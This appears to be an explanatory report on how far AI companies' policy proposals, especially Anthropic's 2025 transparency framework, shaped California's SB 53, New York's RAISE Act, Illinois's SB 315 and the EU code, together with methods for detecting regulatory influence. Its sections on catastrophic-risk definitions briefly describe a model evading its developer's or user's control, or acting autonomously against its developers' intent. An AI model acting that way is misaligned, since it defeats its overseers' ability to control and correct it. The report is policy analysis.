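# How far AI companies' own policy proposals shaped enacted AI law

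## Company proposals and the laws they are compared with

Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI have been telling governments how they would like to be regulated. In July 2025 the European Union issued a code of practice for the makers of the most powerful AI models, and over the next year California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on the same subject. Parts of these texts resemble what the companies had asked for. It is harder to tell whether the companies' proposals caused the resemblance, because legislators, academics and campaigners were working on the same ideas at the same time.

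The laws concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are mentioned most often, though each law has its own definition of the group. Lawmakers are mainly concerned about catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

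### Blueprints

A blueprint is a document in which a company sets out what a law on AI should contain. It may be a list of principles or a full draft bill. The main proposals run as follows:

- 2023: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called on governments to license powerful frontier models.
- 2025: Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a proposal for disclosure rules that would bind only the largest developers.
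- 2026: OpenAI urged state legislators to align their laws with one another, and companies addressed further proposals to Congress.

The first two entries are far apart because a government can refuse to grant a licence, whereas under a disclosure rule the company decides for itself and then explains what it did. None of the laws discussed here requires a licence. The nearest thing is a New York rule that is closer to registration than to permission. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs, before it operates a frontier model there.

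People comparing texts have paid the most attention to Anthropic's document. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares nine bills, codes and proposals. It includes Anthropic's document but leaves out Google's and OpenAI's, because Anthropic published while the state bills were under discussion and addressed its text to legislators at any level of government.

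Besides publishing such ideas, companies write letters to governors and committee chairs and send staff to testify. In April 2026, for example, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by advancing "aligned frameworks" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Governments also ask for companies' views when consulting on a draft, and sometimes after a law has passed. California's Department of Technology must take account of input from industry, among others, whenever it reviews the definitions in the state's law. A company can also give draft text privately to a legislator's office, which leaves little evidence for outsiders to find.

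Other groups use the same routes. In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill by proposing it and working for its passage, while the legislator who carries the bill is called its author. The sponsors of the law California eventually passed were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), listed Anthropic as a supporter.

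Some academics were also involved in more than one of these efforts. CSIS cites Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the expert report behind California's law and was a vice chair in the drafting of the EU code. It concludes that the texts evolved together, with much the same companies, academics and campaigners contributing to each.

### What companies published before any law required it

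A blueprint proposes what everyone should have to do, while a safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The company names capabilities that would be dangerous, sets thresholds for recognising them, tests its models against those thresholds, and says which safeguards it will apply when a model crosses one. It then uses the results in deciding whether to release the model. Frameworks usually also cover how the company protects model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a stolen copy.

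A system card is narrower. It accompanies a particular new model and summarises the testing, the results and the safeguards.

Leading developers were publishing both kinds of document before any legislature required them to. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California's legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. They argued for making it compulsory on the grounds that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. The statute also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, but it accommodates existing practice by letting developers put the required information in the model's system card.

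So a company with good documents had less to fear from the law than one without them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes much of the statute as codifying practices that major companies "already claim to follow". However, CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A law that requires companies to do what they say they do can still be a real burden on those that were not doing it.

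At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments; CSIS counts 20 signatories. The companies promised to assess and reduce the risks of their models, secure their systems, and publish a framework explaining how. The commitments contain no protection for whistleblowers. CSIS ranks them, with Anthropic's proposal, as the lightest of the nine texts it compared, and thinks the wording was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

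When a law requires companies to publish a safety framework, its drafters may have taken the idea from a company's proposal, but they could equally have taken it from the company's existing practice or from a promise it had made to governments in Seoul. An earlier bill is also a possible source.

### SB 1047, the bill California rejected

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced that earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, writes that the first version would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was milder but still much stricter than any AI law an American state has enacted since.

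California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million, along with some costly modified versions of them. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity.

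Before starting to train a model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of it. The developer also had to build the capability to shut down the model completely, including every copy under its control, a requirement that became known as the kill switch. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

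The bill would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from January 2026, and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations updating the bill's thresholds.

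For a first violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For later violations, it could seek up to 30 percent. The maximum penalties were therefore $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold, and $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages.

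Even this bill drew on the industry's own standards. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether the developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener presented the whole bill as codifying commitments that large AI companies had already made.

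*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance to SB 1047 in Silicon Valley and names OpenAI among the opponents. A year earlier, OpenAI had been asking for licensing, which the bill did not include. A company's policy proposals are therefore poor evidence of whether it will accept an actual bill with auditors and fines.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

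The objection about size explains rather little of what followed. Exactly one year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also targets the biggest developers. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 leaves out the kill switch, the duties before training, the yearly audits, the 72-hour deadline and the penalties tied to computing cost, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists among the most controversial parts of the old bill. It also leaves out the release ban.

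### The laws now on the books

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, who published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report supported transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, and his office revised it to match the report more closely.

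| Text | Adoption | Start | Who bears the main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; rewritten March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
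| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Voluntary; Commission able to enforce the underlying AI Act duties since August 2026 | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of others the EU designates | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None under the code itself |

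SB 53 is a disclosure law. A large developer must write and publish its own safety rules, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", and the state can fine it for breaking them. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The framework has to cover ten topics, from capability thresholds to the risks of using a model inside the company, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standard for any of them.

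New York's legislature passed the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely tracks SB 53 in many respects.

The EU's AI Act places four broad duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models: to evaluate them, to assess and mitigate their risks, to report incidents and to keep them secure. It leaves the detail to the code of practice, which providers that sign it can use to show that they are meeting those duties. The code covers more risks than the American laws do, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It also applies to more models because its computing threshold is lower. Using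 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26.

Illinois brought back one part of SB 1047, the annual independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out this requirement, which neither California nor New York has. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, one of the advocates who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks whether a company is complying with its safety framework. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework and still release something dangerous.

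## How influence on a law can be shown

Influence is hard to show because a company can get the law it wanted without having influenced anyone, or change a law and still dislike it. Political scientists faced this problem long before AI, in studies of railways, broadcasting and state legislatures. They have a strict test for regulatory capture, the most serious form of industry influence, and several looser methods for detecting ordinary influence.

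### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of how industry influences regulation in 1971. He concluded that industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Occupational licensing was one of his examples, since a licence keeps competitors out of a trade. He also thought researchers could work out a law's purpose from its effects, by checking who gained and who lost.

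Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who goes looking for winners will find some. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A researcher who alleges capture must therefore supply:

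- an account of the public interest that critics could in principle show to be wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- evidence that the industry sought this shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are much more common. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry to the airline industry, comes closest to meeting the standard among American cases, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

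The public interest is the hardest element to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket using the statute's intent as a benchmark. That helps when an agency has stopped enforcing its own law, but not when companies may have shaped the law itself. Anyone who says that companies captured an AI statute therefore has to say what a better statute would have contained.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They add a category that Stigler neglected, corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules that bind them instead of obtaining rules that keep rivals out. Because the American AI laws put their main duties on the largest developers, corrosive capture is the more likely charge against those laws.

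Companies may also influence a law by shaping what officials know and how they think. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which well-resourced participants submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage in rulemaking. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that public comments alone have this effect in American AI policy. In cultural capture, a term Carpenter and Moss take from James Kwak, officials absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. A statute full of terms from companies' safety frameworks would be consistent with cultural capture, but its drafters might simply have chosen the usual technical words. Carpenter and Moss call for the same proof of intent for cultural capture as for other forms of capture.

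Even a frank letter may not show that a company influenced a law. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that supervised the railways to satisfy public opinion while supervising them almost only in name, and to adopt the railways' point of view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

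### Lobbying as free labour

Much influence comes from helping legislators rather than bribing or persuading them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) address the old puzzle of why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if the aim were to buy votes or change minds. They argue that legislators are short of time and staff, and that lobbyists supply policy analysis, intelligence about what other legislators will do, and labour, such as drafting an amendment or writing a speech.

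In their model a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. Some help works like a simple grant. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway, the legislator saves time and may spend most of it on other causes. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, where the help grows with the effort that the legislator puts in. The price of a unit of progress on the lobbyist's issue, measured in progress given up elsewhere, is then

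price = 1 / (r × (1 + m))

where r is the progress that one unit of effort buys and m is the effort the lobbyist adds for each unit of the legislator's own. If the lobbyist matches the legislator hour for hour, m is 1 and the price halves. The legislator does more on that issue, and something far down the list of priorities gets dropped. Nobody has changed their mind or done anything improper, but groups that can afford lobbyists have gained a larger share of the legislator's attention.

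A study that looks only for legislators who switched sides would miss all of this. The theory also applies to campaigners, who can supply research and drafting without making political donations. It gives at least as much reason to expect influence on SB 53 from the three advocacy groups that sponsored it as from Anthropic. Lobbyists also don't always initiate the help. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) models policymakers who deliberately induce it. A legislator's office may have a company's draft because the office asked for it.

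Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, tested a related idea on the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators write model bills for legislators to introduce in their own states. Leaked ALEC records listed 231 state enactments of its bills in 1995, including 21 in Virginia, the most of any state. Hertel-Fernandez combined these records with a survey of legislators from the same year. The statistical model predicted about 14 enactments in a state where legislators spent the least time on policy work, and about 2 where they spent the most. Conservative legislatures also enacted more ALEC bills.

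California, New York and Illinois were among the five states where legislators introduced the most ALEC bills that year, but of the three, only Illinois was also among the states that enacted the most. California and New York have well-staffed legislatures, and this evidence suggests that such legislatures depend less on borrowed text. It is unclear how far this applies to frontier AI, because a well-staffed legislature may still have nobody who knows how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

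### Comparing texts

The most direct way to look for borrowing is text-reuse analysis, in which software searches bills for passages that match a known document. In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published "Copy, Paste, Legislate", an investigation of nearly a million state and federal bills. USA TODAY and the Republic found that legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills, introduced over eight years, almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law. Over 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry, though liberal groups had written others, and some had uncontroversial aims, such as helping members of the military to vote. The software caught only near-verbatim copying, so it missed ideas that legislators had reworded.

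In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin trained a classifier to recognise shared concepts as well as shared language, to try to catch rewording too. They compared nearly 1,000 leaked business proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They traced 10,370 introduced bills (0.8 percent of all bills introduced) and 1,573 enacted ones (0.7 percent of all bills enacted) to the proposals.

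*Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compares more than 2,400 state bills with over 1,000 model bills, and finds that lawmakers write their own text or borrow from other states more often than they copy model bills. For AI laws, this means that if California's statute resembles a company's proposal and New York then copies California, the New York law's resemblance to the proposal is not a second piece of evidence of the company's influence.

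A match between a company's proposal and a law is stronger evidence of influence when the same clause rarely appears without borrowing. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose researchers knew which AI bills' drafters used a company's blueprint, and counted how often two clauses appeared in the bills. One clause is generic, such as a duty to publish a safety framework, and the other is distinctive, such as an exemption with an unusual dollar figure.

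| Clause | Share of bills drafted with the blueprint | Share of bills drafted without it | Ratio | Chance that the drafters used the blueprint, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Distinctive | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |

The generic clause is nearly worthless as evidence because it appears in most bills, whether or not they were drafted with the blueprint. Finding the distinctive clause turns even odds into odds of 8 to 1, although more than half of the bills drafted with the blueprint lack it. The final probability also depends on the initial one. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin traced 0.8 percent of introduced bills to business proposals, and starting from that figure, finding the distinctive clause would raise the chance only to about 6 percent. A much higher starting point is reasonable for AI bills, since the companies were openly lobbying on them.

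The 5 percent is the weakest number in the table. If drafters could also have found the distinctive clause in the Seoul commitments, or in a safety framework that a developer had already published, the true figure might be 30 percent, and the ratio would fall to 1.3. A common source also limits what a long list of matches can prove. Two distinctive clauses with separate origins would give a ratio of 64, but two clauses from the same Seoul document would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Even drafters who certainly used the blueprint may have already wanted the rule and taken only the wording, which is the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff describe.

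### Comparing requests with results

A law may do what a company asked without using any of the company's wording, so researchers also measure preference attainment by listing a group's requests and counting how many the final law meets. Tran and colleagues report that computational studies of this type have found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final federal rules contain.

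A high score is hard to interpret because companies choose what to ask for. A company that expects a disclosure law and asks for one will score perfectly, even though it may have affected nothing. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021), based on hundreds of internal company documents, quotes a 2018 Amazon policy update about a California privacy bill. Amazon wrote that it would "strongly prefer no regulation", but that if regulation became inevitable it would seek amendments to narrow it. Someone scoring Amazon on its amendments might record a success, even though the law was a complete defeat for a company that preferred no regulation. Hertel-Fernandez concedes that even leaked documents do not establish what businesses want when they are not being strategic.

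Counting requests also gives each one equal weight, so a minor change to a definition counts as much as an exemption from liability. It also misses anything legislators never proposed because they knew companies would fight it.

Late endorsements also inflate the score, because a company that backs a bill in its final weeks will agree with nearly everything in it. Its endorsement cannot explain clauses that were already in the first draft. The company may have changed its position to match the bill, or legislators may have amended the bill earlier to win its support. A researcher can tell which happened only by checking the dates and the drafts.

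Withdrawn support can be more informative. Microsoft had promoted a privacy bill in Washington State for years before a Democratic committee chair added a limited right for consumers to sue. GeekWire's *Industry-backed digital privacy bill sees head-spinning changes* reports that technology lobbyists then turned against the bill en masse, and that Microsoft's representative was not on the list of supporters at the next hearing. Their reaction showed which provision the companies cared about most. Had that version passed, it would have been an example of an inverted proposal, in which legislators respond with the opposite of what the company asked for.

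### Following drafts and letters

In process tracing, researchers follow a provision through drafts, e-mails and letters to establish who had the text first and how it entered the bill. In 2017, for instance, the office of Robin Vos, speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly, sent the legislature's drafting staff a document and asked them to have it "drafted as stated". The Center for Public Integrity and its partners identified the document as a model bill on campus speech from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank. This leaves little doubt about the text's source, although the bill did not pass.

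Reuters used public-records requests to show how Amazon influenced a Washington State law on biometric data, such as face scans and voice recordings. E-mails between lawmakers and Amazon's lobbyists showed that lawmakers had inserted language from Amazon and other firms, often word for word. Amazon's policy team then reported internally that the law would have "little, if any" direct effect on the company's practices. Amazon had left trade groups that it helped fund to oppose the bill at hearings and had never taken a public position itself, so a search for statements under its own name would have found nothing.

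Virginia's 2021 consumer privacy law is the best-known case of a technology company reportedly supplying a first draft. Reuters says Amazon wrote the bill. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* cites an earlier report by the news site Protocol that Amazon was the original author, with input from Microsoft. Issue One, a campaign group, attributes the draft to an Amazon lobbyist. According to Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), Amazon had decided years earlier to cultivate the bill's sponsor, State Senator David Marsden, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict.

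Text comparison alone would have suggested sources other than Amazon for the Virginia bill. EFF, a digital-rights group, traced the bill to the Washington State bill that Microsoft supported. Libin, Marmor and Reynolds (2021), in *Virginia Poised to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law*, also found concepts from California and European Union law in the Virginia bill. Amazon could have written the draft and still have invented very little of it, so a common source can hide a company's role as well as exaggerate it.

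Internal documents also need caution because employees can have good reason to claim victories, as Amazon's policy staff did. The company required them to log their meetings with politicians and circulated everyone's figures each quarter. Amazon said that Reuters had drawn incorrect conclusions from early and incomplete drafts.

### What would have passed anyway

Drafts and letters can show that a company contacted lawmakers, but showing influence also requires evidence that the law would otherwise have been different. In 2017 an Amazon manager asked Illinois's governor, Bruce Rauner, to veto a bill that required companies to get permission before tracking people's phones, and passed on a trade group's warning about lost investment and jobs. Rauner vetoed the bill and cited lost jobs. Amazon's team took credit internally. But the veto came days after Amazon had announced a competition for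 its second headquarters, which Illinois wanted for Chicago, and a Republican governor might have rejected the bill without hearing from anyone. The e-mails show that the argument reached the governor's office, but not which of these factors led to the veto.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a company's lobbying, so they compare the enacted law with a substitute, such as the law in a similar state where the company did not lobby, a draft from before it got involved, or the same legislator's previous bill. Similar states are poor comparisons if they copy one another. An earlier bill may be a poor comparison too. SB 53 was a large concession to developers compared with SB 1047, but it imposed new burdens on them compared with no law at all. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* makes the same point with the example of an industry that persuades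 a regulator to reduce a rule's cost to the industry from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The industry has gained from lobbying but is still worse off than it would be without regulation.

To judge the companies' influence, researchers need to compare the law California enacted with the bill that the same legislature would have passed, and the same governor signed, if the developers had kept quiet in 2025. SB 1047 cannot serve as that bill, because Newsom had already vetoed it and the companies had lobbied against it too. Since the bill is hypothetical, researchers have to argue for what it would have contained, using the governor's stated objections, the drafts that predate a company's proposal, and what everyone else was asking for at the time.

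## Anthropic's 2025 proposal and California's SB 53, clause by clause

Anthropic published its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* on 7 July 2025, twelve weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Its two pages of numbered points cover which companies the rules should apply to, what those companies should do before releasing a model, what they should publish and how the government should enforce the rules. In a post the same day, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company offered the text for federal, state or international use. The post mentioned neither California nor SB 53. Axios's report on the announcement focused more on how many company ideas would appear in the Trump administration's AI action plan.

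The law that the California Legislature enacted is sixteen pages long, so much of it has no counterpart in the proposal.

| Provision | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those above a combination of thresholds for computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and R&D | Those above 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
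| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one, covering ten topics |
| Changes to the framework | Framework explains how the company will make them | Yearly review; new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Document at release | System card or similar | Transparency report, for which a system card will do |
| Redactions | Identify and justify briefly | Describe and justify |
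| Five-year retention | Copies of the framework and its updates | Unredacted versions of redacted material |
| False statements | Ban covers compliance with the framework | Ban covers compliance and catastrophic risk |
| Penalties | Attorney general seeks civil penalties; no amount given | Attorney general seeks up to $1 million per violation |
| Right to cure | 30 days | None |
| Responsible officer | Named in the framework | None |
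| Certification of compliance | Before release and in public | None |
| Catastrophic risk | No numerical test | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| Incident reports | None | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Risk from internal use | No separate duty | Framework must cover it; regular summaries to the state |
| Whistleblowers | Framework describes the company's processes and protections | Enforceable rights and an anonymous channel |
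| Smaller frontier developers | Exempt | Lighter duties |
| Public computing | None | Plan for a state cluster, CalCompute |

### Which companies the rules cover

Both texts put the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. Anthropic left its thresholds open, but gave examples it had discussed internally of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. SB 53 is more lenient on coverage, with a revenue cutoff five times as high ($500 million) and no spending test. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars and is training a frontier model, but has not yet sold anything, would have had to publish a safety framework under Anthropic's example thresholds but does not have to under SB 53. A large company's AI subsidiary cannot avoid the requirement just because it has no revenue of its own, since SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliated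 companies.

Anthropic's proposal would have exempted smaller companies altogether, but SB 53 gives some duties to every developer that crosses the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. For each new frontier model, the developer must publish a short report listing its website, contact details, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, respect whistleblowers' rights and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the civil penalty clause covers only large developers, so the attorney general cannot use it against a smaller one that ignores these duties.

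Anthropic also wanted someone to review the thresholds periodically. SB 53 assigns the review to California's Department of Technology, which must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### The framework and the system card

Both texts would hold a company to safety rules that it writes itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear. Much will depend on how the company phrased its commitments. A developer can plainly break a commitment such as "we will test every model for this capability before release," but can hardly break one such as "we may consult outside experts where appropriate."

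The required contents overlap only in part. Anthropic's seven items include how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, which models the framework applies to and how the company will revise it. SB 53's ten topics cover these too and add the use of third-party assessors, the security of model weights, incident response and the risks of using a model inside the company.

SB 53 is also stricter about revisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked each material change against the company's own changelog or announcement. Eight of the revisions came with such an account. For 64 percent of the material changes in those eight, a reader of the account alone could not have learned what had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, the account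 did not mention the kind of commitment involved. Weakened commitments were more likely to go unannounced than strengthened ones.

The 64 percent figure breaks down into 60 percent for revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for those made afterwards. With only three revisions in the first group and five in the second, the difference shows little about the law's effect. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Even without these statistics, the statute has a clear gap, because a company must justify a revision but can do so without listing what it changed. Zhu recommends requiring that list.

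The proposal and the law are closer on system cards. Anthropic wanted each card to summarise the developer's tests, their results and the mitigations that its framework required. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, the results, the other steps they took under their frameworks, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law applies to new and substantially modified models. Anthropic's proposal applied to new models and to existing ones that gained a substantial new capability, which would usually cover the same models.

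### Redactions, records and false statements

Both texts let companies withhold some information if they explain why. Anthropic's proposal would have let them redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. SB 53 leaves out confidential business information, which is much broader than trade secrets and could cover an embarrassing test result or an unannounced launch date. It adds redactions to protect national security or comply with other laws. Anthropic wanted companies to identify and justify each redaction "briefly", while SB 53 requires them to describe its character and justification as far as they can without revealing what it protects.

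Both texts also set a five-year retention period, but for different material. Anthropic's proposal would have required companies to keep old versions of the framework, so that an investigator could check what a company had promised at the time of a release. SB 53 requires companies to keep the information they redact, but does not expressly require them to keep a superseded framework that they published in full.

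SB 53's ban on false statements is broader than the one Anthropic proposed, and may also be stricter about intent. Anthropic's proposed ban covered statements about a company's compliance with its framework. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. It exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly announced that all the promised tests were complete could put the company in breach. Anthropic's proposal might not have covered that case. It banned "intentionally false or materially misleading" statements, and a court would have had to decide whether "intentionally" applied to "materially misleading" as well as to "false".

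In its post, Anthropic described this ban as a protection for whistleblowers. Existing laws often protect employees who report a violation of the law, but publishing a false claim about a voluntary safety policy might not be illegal. Once lying about the framework is illegal, an employee who reports the lie is protected. The clause can work this way in California, which already bars employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 keeps that general protection for staff whom its own whistleblower rules don't cover.

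### Penalties and the missing clauses

Anthropic suggested that the attorney general should seek civil penalties for "material violations" but named no figure. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty and bases the amount on the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty clause does not require a violation to be material, though some of the duties it enforces have their own materiality tests.

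The full statute has no right to cure, no duty to name a responsible officer and no certification of compliance.

Anthropic's proposal covers the right to cure in only one line. Such a right normally lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within a set time after the government notifies it. Thirty days would be enough for a developer that had forgotten to post a system card. It is harder to see how a developer could cure a violation if it had released a model without the tests it had promised, since the public would already be using the model. In California, the attorney general can sue in either case without first giving the developer time to fix the violation.

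The responsible officer is the part of the proposal most recognisable as Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework of 2023, committed it to appointing a "Responsible Scaling Officer". SB 53 requires a company to describe its internal governance practices, which it could do by naming an officer or by describing a committee.

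Anthropic's proposal would have required a company to confirm before releasing a model that it had implemented its framework, and then to publish a certificate of compliance. SB 53 requires the company to summarise the steps it took and forbids it to lie about them, but does not require it to declare that it met every requirement. SB 53 also omits the annual statement that SB 1047 would have required from a senior executive.

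Of these clauses, the right to cure would have helped developers and the other two would have given them extra work. SB 53 therefore cannot simply be a company's text with either the burdens or the favours removed.

### What counts as catastrophic

Anthropic's definition covers specific threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and significant harm that models cause by acting autonomously against the intent of their developers and users. It has no minimum number of victims.

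Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count towards the 50. AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* describes the test as 50 deaths, and so does the synopsis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet it. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

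- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The differences are clearest in particular cases. The answers for the proposal are less certain because its wording is so short.

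| Would the risk of this event count? | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that injures 30 people | Yes | No, too few victims |
| A model acts against its developer's and user's wishes and causes $200 million of damage | Probably | No, too little damage |
| A criminal tells a model to attack a power grid, and it does so unsupervised, causing $2 billion of damage | Probably not, since it did what its user wanted | Yes |
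| A hacker directs a model through every step of the same attack | No | No, since a human was in charge |

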